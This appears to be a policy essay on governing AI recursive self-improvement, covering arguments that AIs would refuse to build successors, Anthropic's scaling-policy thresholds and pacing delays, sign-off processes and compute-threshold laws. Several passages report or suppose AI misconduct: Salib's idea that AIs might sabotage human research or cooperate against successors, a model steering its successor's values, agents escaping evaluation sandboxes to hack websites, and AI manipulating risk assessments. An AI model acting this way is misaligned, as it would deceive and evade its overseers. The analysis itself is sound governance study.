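Changes made in the middle of a task are harder to review. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a coding agent that alters its own tools while it works. A person who wanted to approve every change would have to interrupt the work each time. It is more practical to decide beforehand which files the agent may edit, and to keep its monitoring, its tests and the model's weights out of its reach.

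### Gans's argument that an AI would hold back

AI systems might themselves refuse to build more capable successors, even if people allowed it. The economist Joshua Gans made an early version of this argument. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes all the world's resources to do so. In Gans's model, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one at no cost, and weaker agents cannot band together. The paperclip AI starts with no power at all. The argument then runs as follows:

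1. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals.
2. To gain power, it therefore has to switch on an AI that specialises in gaining power.
3. Switching on another agent costs the creator everything if that agent has different interests, wants more resources than the creator can spare, and is stronger.
4. The power specialist would meet all three conditions.
5. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it leaves the specialist switched off.

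An AI with enough metal for 1,000 paperclips can make all 1,000 without doing anything else, but if it creates the specialist, it loses the metal and makes none.

Gans's argument does little to rule out recursive self-improvement. He expects the paperclip AI to switch on research specialists freely, because in his model they have no power to seize anything. But an AI that builds a better AI researcher is doing what the self-improvement loop requires. A very good AI researcher would probably also be good at getting hold of computers and money, but that would contradict the model's assumption that research and power are separate skills.

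Gans considers two ways the argument could fail. First, the paperclip AI might design a specialist whose only goal was to hand over what it gained. He replies that the specialist could never be certain its work was finished. Since being switched off is irreversible, it would have a reason to keep running and accumulating power. Second, an AI might improve itself directly while committing its later self to the original goal. Gans leaves open whether this is possible, but if it is, the danger to people returns.

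### Salib's broader version

The legal scholar Peter Salib does not assume that improvement requires a specialist. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear advanced AI apply equally to an AI that is considering a successor. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, whatever it does or doesn't feel. His argument has five steps:

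1. A system can be highly capable whatever its goals are, so greater ability does not guarantee that a successor will share its creator's goals.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire resources and protect itself, which can bring it into conflict with its creator.
3. Making a successor share its creator's goals is about as hard for an AI as for a person.
4. An AI will probably be able to see this danger before it can improve itself, and to improve itself before it can solve the problem of shared goals.
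5. AIs that do not want successors could cooperate to prevent them.

The third step is the least obvious, because an AI might copy its own goal into its successor. Salib answers that the copy could become a competitor. If the original cares about the paperclips it makes itself, an exact copy will care about the paperclips the copy makes, and the two will compete for the same metal.

Giving both systems a shared reward would not solve the problem either, because training can produce goals that differ from the reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a game with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal, while its successor comes to value casting it. To pass on its real goal, the original would have to find that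 goal in its billions of weights, which nobody yet knows how to do.

For the fourth step, Salib considers all six orders in which the three abilities could appear. In three of them, an AI can align a successor with its own goals before it can build a better one, so it would improve itself as soon as it could. He thinks these orders are unlikely, but that it would be good news if they were likely, because aligning AI would have to be easier than improving it, which people can already do. In the order he considers most likely, an AI would see the danger first and wait. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have a say.

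AIs might cooperate more easily than people do, since there may be few AIs at first and they may be able to read one another's code. Salib says they might also sabotage human research, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs. He suggests that this could keep people from building something dangerous. But a company whose models secretly damaged its research would already have lost control of them.

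### Whether a system would refuse

Salib first posted the paper in 2023, and in the 2024 version he wrote that GPT-4 could explain the danger but was not yet very good at AI research. Anthropic's models now write most of its code, and the company's progress has sped up. This is evidence against a levelling-off, but it is not decisive, because the models do not decide whether a successor gets built. Salib noted in the interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024) that the leading companies are deliberately building systems to help them improve AI. His argument applies more directly to an AI that acts independently than to one that carries out research tasks for a company.

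An AI could also become more capable without creating a rival. It could run on faster chips, use better tools, or make temporary copies of itself that shut down after one task. Salib replies that copies may compete, that building better hardware would attract attention, and that even a large increase in speed might change what a system values. These replies are not very persuasive for modest improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on SWE-bench while its underlying model stayed fixed. An AI that feared being replaced could keep making such changes until it reached the limits of its model.

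Not every system that can improve AI would see the danger, either. Salib argues that deliberate self-improvement requires an understanding of one's own goals, and that this is enough to recognise the risk. But an agent can raise a model's test score without considering what goals the new model will have. Salib accepts that such narrow systems would be a serious danger, though he does not count their work as self-improvement. If hundreds of agents each do a small part of the work, it is even less likely that any of them will see the result as its own replacement.

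Even a system that sees the risk might accept it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. The disagreement with Salib is partly about how much an AI stands to gain. Suppose a successor would be ten times as good at achieving its creator's goal if it shared that goal, but would ruin everything if it did not. An AI that cared only about the expected result would build the successor if it thought the chance of a shared goal was above 10%.

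If the company plans to replace a model in six months anyway, the model cannot protect its goals by refusing to help. It might do better to help and try to influence its successor's values, which would worry the company more than a refusal.

There is little experimental evidence on what models would choose. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 experiments in which six models modified themselves. The models were most likely to settle on a stable version when they had complete freedom, and in that condition all of them adopted prosocial values. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet settled in every run, after rejecting about 70% of their own drafts. They also ran the most comparisons between versions, so they may have stopped because further changes did not help rather than out of caution about the result. The experiments did not test whether models would choose to build a stronger AI with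 different weights.

If an AI system were really reluctant, a company could try to train the reluctance away or give the work to another model. Salib's argument would then offer people little protection unless the reluctant system could resist the company's efforts.

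## Decisions inside AI companies about the next model

If AI systems will not hold back by themselves, the choice falls to the people who run the companies. They make four decisions in each cycle: how to divide the chips, whether to start the main training run, whether staff and agents may use the finished model, and whether customers may.

### From dividing the chips to releasing the model

Managers can move chips between customers, experiments and safety work at any time, and they don't have to tell anyone outside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, puts one officer in charge of finding enough resources to carry out the policy, but it sets no limit on how much compute the company may use to make models more capable.

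Executives must explicitly approve the main training run, but they decide before the model exists, when they can only forecast what it will be able to do.

Once training ends, people can test the model and decide whether to use it inside the company. This decision matters most for the self-improvement loop, because a model in internal use can work on its successor even if the company doesn't release it.

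Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which the company reserved for internal use. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than its predecessors on AECI, the company's benchmark index, a gain equal to about a month's progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out some general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. If so, a model can contribute a great deal to AI self-improvement while showing little gain on a general index.

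Anthropic's policy identifies AI systems used extensively inside AI companies as the most likely source of sabotage in the near term, because they could manipulate how those companies train their next models and the evidence people use to judge whether those models are safe.

Outsiders learn late about a new model's internal use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has already publicly analysed. The 30 days begin at that determination, which may come after staff have started using the model. A model could therefore work on its successor for more than a month before anyone outside the company knew it existed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal use, so the company does at least treat internal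 use as a separate decision.

### Thresholds for AI research ability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies specifying in advance which AI abilities would require stronger precautions. All three include the ability to do AI research, but they set different thresholds for it.

Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It contains two tests, and passing either is enough. Under one, the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

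- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it ever sustained without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of this doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

The policy gives an example of a doubled rate. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, together equivalent to nine times as much compute. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making each researcher twice as productive would probably not be enough to double the rate.

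OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The table uses the 2025 version of each. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions of its own policy between February and July 2026.

| Policy | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, externally reviewed risk reports |
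| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
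| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Better protection against theft, and a safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | The same, with stricter security |

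A company whose pace of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's test but fall far short of OpenAI's upper level, which requires a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's lower level is much easier to reach. It describes an assistant that sounds much like the company's own "automated research intern".

The responses differ even more, and only OpenAI's upper level calls for a halt. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, similarly committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

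The second list is much stricter. Past the research threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even its chief executive, with the highest level of access, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that nobody has trained dangerous goals into them, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard by itself.

### How Anthropic came to say it had crossed the threshold

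A threshold based on acceleration is hard to define. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

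That revision took effect one week before the August risk report's cutoff date for covering Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz considers the new wording acceptable but hard to follow. He is more worried about the habit of setting commitments aside. If a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect any leading company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it, and he thinks companies should honour their commitments even then.

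In August, Anthropic still judged that it had not reached the threshold, SiliconANGLE reported. In early autumn, according to Mowshowitz, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In early November, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, METR published its estimate of doubled progress and its view that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

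Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She had not seen the redacted evidence and relied on her colleagues' reading of it.

Anthropic agreed within days, but on different grounds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended prospectus of November 10 in which the company said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

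Cotra's reading seems more natural, because the policy's test concerns the company's rate of progress rather than any one model. The lower end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, would not count as a doubling. But METR measured the speed-up relative to a period that ended in October 2025, when Anthropic's engineers had already been using Claude Code for months. If AI was already contributing significantly by then, progress without AI would have been slower, and the true multiple would be higher. The second part of the test requires only that AI's role be plausible, which METR's estimate of 80% easily satisfies.

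Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the research threshold. If the company crosses the threshold because of models it has not built yet, no existing model has to carry that label. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to the security work, logs and tests in its plan, but it does not require anyone to stop, and the models can continue their research in the meantime.

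### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced restraints that its policy did not require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

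As a third measure, Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research into making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require every frontier company to wait longer, 60 to 90 days.

The six-week delay will probably have very little effect. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

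Most of the self-improvement loop continues during the delay. Researchers and agents can keep testing new methods, perhaps on some of the chips that pretraining would have used, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. The existing models also keep working, and the company loses only the extra research the next model would have done if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

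The following rough estimate of this loss is not the AI Futures Project's own. If the next model makes research *s* times as fast as the current one does, doing 42 days of research with the current model wastes 42 − 42/*s* days. That is two days if the next model makes research 5% faster, nearly three if it makes research 7% faster, and 21 if it doubles the speed. A six-week delay therefore matters little as long as each model is only slightly better at research than the last.

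The 14-day wait is shorter but applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waits of this kind in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Each delay is more than twice as long as the wait itself because the wait repeats with each generation. The delays are still short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

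These results and the estimate of two to three days have different end points, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a short wait in every cycle slows the loop more than a longer delay that happens once. A wait also slows research more when the new model is a larger improvement over the previous one. Anthropic described the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as much larger than the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2, so keeping researchers away from a model like Mythos Preview would have slowed their work far more than keeping them away from Model 2 for the same time.

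None of this comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in the first of his two essays on pacing, where he wrote that such a delay before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60-day wait would add only about four months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the shorter, 14-day wait. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

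Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

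### What a minimum cycle time can prevent

A wait of only days can still rule out the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion, because the time each generation takes matters more to such an explosion than the size of each improvement, as the philosopher Toby Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Some models of self-improvement predict a singularity in the mathematical sense, meaning that capability passes every finite level before a certain date. Ord treats the loop as a series of separate cycles and finds that a singularity requires both that the gains add up without limit and that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time. The second condition is harder to meet. If the time per cycle never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount.

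Suppose the first cycle takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and so on. After *n* cycles, the total time is 12 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) months, which approaches 12 months but never reaches it. If capability doubles in every cycle, it passes every finite level within the year.

If each cycle also has to wait half a month for someone's approval, the total becomes 12 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) + *n*/2 months. Ten cycles take about 17 months instead of 12, twenty take 22, and a hundred take 62. The total now grows without limit, so there is no longer a singularity. Ord does not discuss approvals in this way. This is an inference from his result, and it holds only if every cycle has to wait.

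Ord doubts that generation times could fall to nearly zero, since training a model always takes some time. Growth can still be extremely fast without a singularity. If capability doubled every two weeks, it would double 26 times in a year.

| Shortest possible cycle | Cycles in a year | Growth in a year if each cycle doubles capability |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
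| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

Anthropic's example is a useful comparison if capability here means the equivalent in training compute. In that example, a normal year brought a ninefold increase, and "dramatic acceleration" an 81-fold one. If capability doubled once per cycle, a 90-day minimum would keep growth closer to the normal rate, and a 60-day minimum would keep it just below the accelerated one. A 14-day minimum would hardly restrain growth until the loop had become extremely fast.

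A minimum cycle time limits how often the company can build a new model but not how much each model improves on the last, so a cycle could bring more than one doubling. Ord shows that if the gain in each cycle grows with the square of the system's ability, growth remains faster than exponential even when the cycles never get shorter. A company allowed four new models a year would have a good reason to make each improvement as large as possible. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the intermediate ones.

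The wait would also have to cover harness changes and small weight updates. Anthropic's wait applies to models that advance the frontier of capabilities, and the company decides which models qualify. An automated laboratory could therefore follow the rule and still improve its research agents every day.

For now, training takes up most of the cycle. If training lasts about three months, as Forethought estimates, waiting another 14 days lengthens the cycle by about 16%. The same wait would double a cycle that had shrunk to two weeks.

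### When approval is informed and when it is a formality

A waiting period is useful only if someone examines the model during it and can still reject the model at the end. Anthropic's 14-day wait, as Amodei describes it, doesn't require either condition. It ends after two weeks without anyone's approval, whatever anyone has found. The value of a stronger rule, such as the December 2026 proposal for human sign-off on every successor model, would depend on what the person signing knew and whether they were free to refuse.

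Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts assess the risks, draft a report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans may go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models are creating the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, and staff can report breaches anonymously.

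This is more scrutiny than a signature from one hurried manager. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and does not tie them to particular models. When it starts using a risky model internally between reports, the next report covers how it made that decision and whether it was reasonable. If training a successor takes three months, the model may have finished helping with the training before that report comes out. Any effective approval therefore has to happen in the review before internal use, and outsiders learn less about that review.

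The quality of the evidence is another problem. METR's review found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. Whoever approved the report made the right decision, but without enough evidence to support it.

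In another case, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's AI agents had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Until then, anyone who approved a model based on such tests would have believed that the agents could not reach the internet.

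These problems get worse as AI does more of the research. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might come to produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and might be capable of manipulating it. The August report includes a review by Claude of the report's own argument. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised a concern about the alignment tests that he shares, so it had some substance. But if copies of the same model produce the evidence, the summary and a favourable review, the executive who receives them has heard from only one source.

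An informed approval therefore needs some evidence produced without the model's help. Outside evaluators can provide it if they get enough access. Amodei has proposed placing them inside companies with the same access as employees, and says that Anthropic has begun to do so. The evaluators also need enough time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers for comments within 30 days, so a 14-day wait would end before they had finished.

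A sign-off is a formality when the person would have signed whatever the evidence showed. Suppose an executive receives a long risk report on Friday, and the company's agents are due to switch to the new model on Monday. Teams have planned around the switch, a competitor has just announced something similar, and no one has said which result would be bad enough to cancel it. The executive may read every page and still have no real decision to make. The signature would mean much more if the company had agreed beforehand that one particular test result would postpone the switch, and had kept the old model running in case it was needed.

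Policies like Anthropic's were originally meant to secure agreement on such results in advance. The company now says that it can't specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will be needed, and asks instead for strong arguments that the risk is low. This is honest about the state of the science, but it makes refusal harder, because people who want to go ahead can usually find an argument.

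Anthropic's leaders have shown that they can hold back, at some sacrifice to the company, by delaying a training run and withholding models from customers. It is harder for an outsider to tell whether they would keep a promising model from their own researchers for as long as the evidence remained unclear. Doing so would slow the self-improvement loop the most, but it would also give an advantage to any competitor that did not do the same.

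### Competition and the antitrust suit

Anthropic cited competition as its reason for no longer promising to pause regardless of what others did. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed that July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

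Anthropic's strictest promises now depend on its competitors. If it has built or is about to build a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will build one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

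Neither promise covers the case in which several companies are close together and one has weak protections. That looks like the most probable case and the one where a delay would be most useful. Since November 10, Anthropic has expected to build models past the threshold, but with OpenAI so close behind or ahead, it could hardly claim clear evidence of a lasting lead. In its policy, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

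Amodei believes that one company's example can lead others to follow. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A 14-day wait might well spread in this way, since it is a small burden. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading, though a few hours of trading are weak evidence.

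A wait long enough to change the outcome would cost much more, and a company would want to know that its competitors were waiting too. Arranging this could be illegal. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to hold back better products, usually to protect the customers who pay for them.

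Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier, so OpenAI and Anthropic may agree more about the aim than about what the law allows. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

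A company that delays its own model without consulting anyone faces the least risk from such a suit, and Anthropic presents its November measures as voluntary and unilateral. Promises that depend on competitors' actions are probably riskier, because a public offer to slow down if others do can look like an invitation to make a deal. Even if the subscribers lose, the suit may make executives more cautious about making such promises. If a law imposed the same delay on every developer, they would not need to agree among themselves.

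## Laws on large training runs and government approval

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get permission before a training run. The existing laws apply to models based on the number of operations used to train them, and they require documents, tests and reports from the developers.

### How a compute threshold works

A training-compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a law applies to a model. A developer can calculate before a run starts whether the model will exceed it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations. This is just under a threshold of 10^26, and training on five trillion more tokens would exceed it.

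Legislators liked compute thresholds in large part because developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists, and people can argue about what the results mean. Compute had also tracked capability fairly well in the years before legislators wrote the laws. And because so much compute is expensive, the rules don't cover universities and small firms.

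President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later put the same threshold into law. The EU chose 10^25, which only the largest models had reached when its legislators were negotiating in 2023.

### What four laws require

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Permission needed? | Internal use |
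|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models, since August 2025 | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | No | Largely outside, if the model never reaches the market |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each release; report critical incidents within 15 days | No | Covered by the framework and by regular summaries to the state |
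| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No | Covered by the framework |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, on California's model | Publish a framework; report incidents; undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | No | Covered through the framework |

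Under the EU Act, the two weeks start when a model meets the threshold or when its developer learns that it will, which may be before training ends. The developer can then argue that the model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. It can order a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it, but usually only after the model is on sale.

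The EU AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model used only to help build the next one. If the company sells the model in Europe, its duty to assess risks includes those that arose during development.

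SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A company's published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, unless it proposes another reasonable schedule. The office has no power to refuse anything in the summary. Training a successor takes about three months, so a company could finish training one before the state receives a summary about the model that helped build it.

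*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for large developers and that the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. SB 53 has the same maximum for each violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on chips and other infrastructure about every 13 minutes. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits could show whether a company follows its framework, but the company still writes that framework.

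### Most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, so a legislator relying on them would have expected a 10^26 threshold to cover more models than it does.

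*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder McCandlish that the low figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the line and Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below it.

If he is right, SB 53 still applies to Anthropic, because one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the law requires release reports and summaries on internal use only for models above the threshold, so Opus 4.8 could write code and run experiments for its successor without being subject to those requirements. A more efficient company that never trained a model above the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53, however capable its models were.

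According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident out of scope. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lower threshold might not have made the incident reportable in California, because a break-in at another company that hurts nobody does not clearly fit SB 53's definition of a critical incident. The definition covers incidents that involve death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

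### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26/6^*t* operations *t* years from now.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Cost at $3 per chip-hour |
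|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | $208 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | $35 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | $5.8 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | $1 million |

After about 15 months, developers could build an equally capable model without reaching even the EU's threshold. After two years, a well-funded start-up could afford to build one.

Other estimates of efficiency growth give quite different dates. Cunningham and colleagues report that pretraining efficiency at the frontier grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and at that rate the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 would take two and a half years. If AI doubled the pace that Ho and colleagues measured, so that each year brought two years' worth of efficiency gains, the same fall would take less than eight months.

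Nesov guesses that training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods found since then have made training about three times as efficient. If so, a company using those methods could now train an equally good model with about 10^26 operations, right at the threshold.

The table may exaggerate the erosion, because some methods, like multi-query attention, help mostly in large runs. Suppose a year's improvements make a run of 10^26 operations six times as efficient, but a smaller run only four times as efficient. Matching the capability of the original 10^26 run a year later would then take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, rather than 1.7 × 10^25. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this has little effect on forecasts of an intelligence explosion, since companies probably measure their progress every few months at close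 to their current scale. The problem is larger for a legal threshold, whose usefulness depends on what developers can do with much smaller runs several years later.

Some erosion may also be harmless. A model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous once everyone else has used similar models to fix those flaws. The ability to do AI research does not become less dangerous in this way, because it is just as useful to a company building a successor no matter how many competitors have it.

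### What counting one run leaves out

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold, and that this final run takes a tenth of its research and development compute, as Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI suggest. The company uses the other 8.1 × 10^26 operations on everything else, which is enough for 8,100 experiments of 10^23 operations each. Together these experiments would use about eight times the threshold, though each would use only a thousandth of it.

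A law that counts training operations also leaves out inference. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token. For a model with 450 billion active weights, Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 series, 10^26 operations would produce roughly 110 trillion tokens. That is enough for 100,000 agents to write 100 tokens a second each for about four months. Once agents do most of a company's research, the law would not count most of its research labour.

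The laws also differ in which computation they count towards a single model's total. The preamble to the EU Act includes operations used to generate synthetic data for the model. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, but does not mention the computation used to produce synthetic data. A company could therefore train a very large model, use it to write training material for a smaller one, and keep the smaller one's official count low. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

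### Lower thresholds, capability tests and caps on research

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of improvement, so the threshold would have to keep falling.

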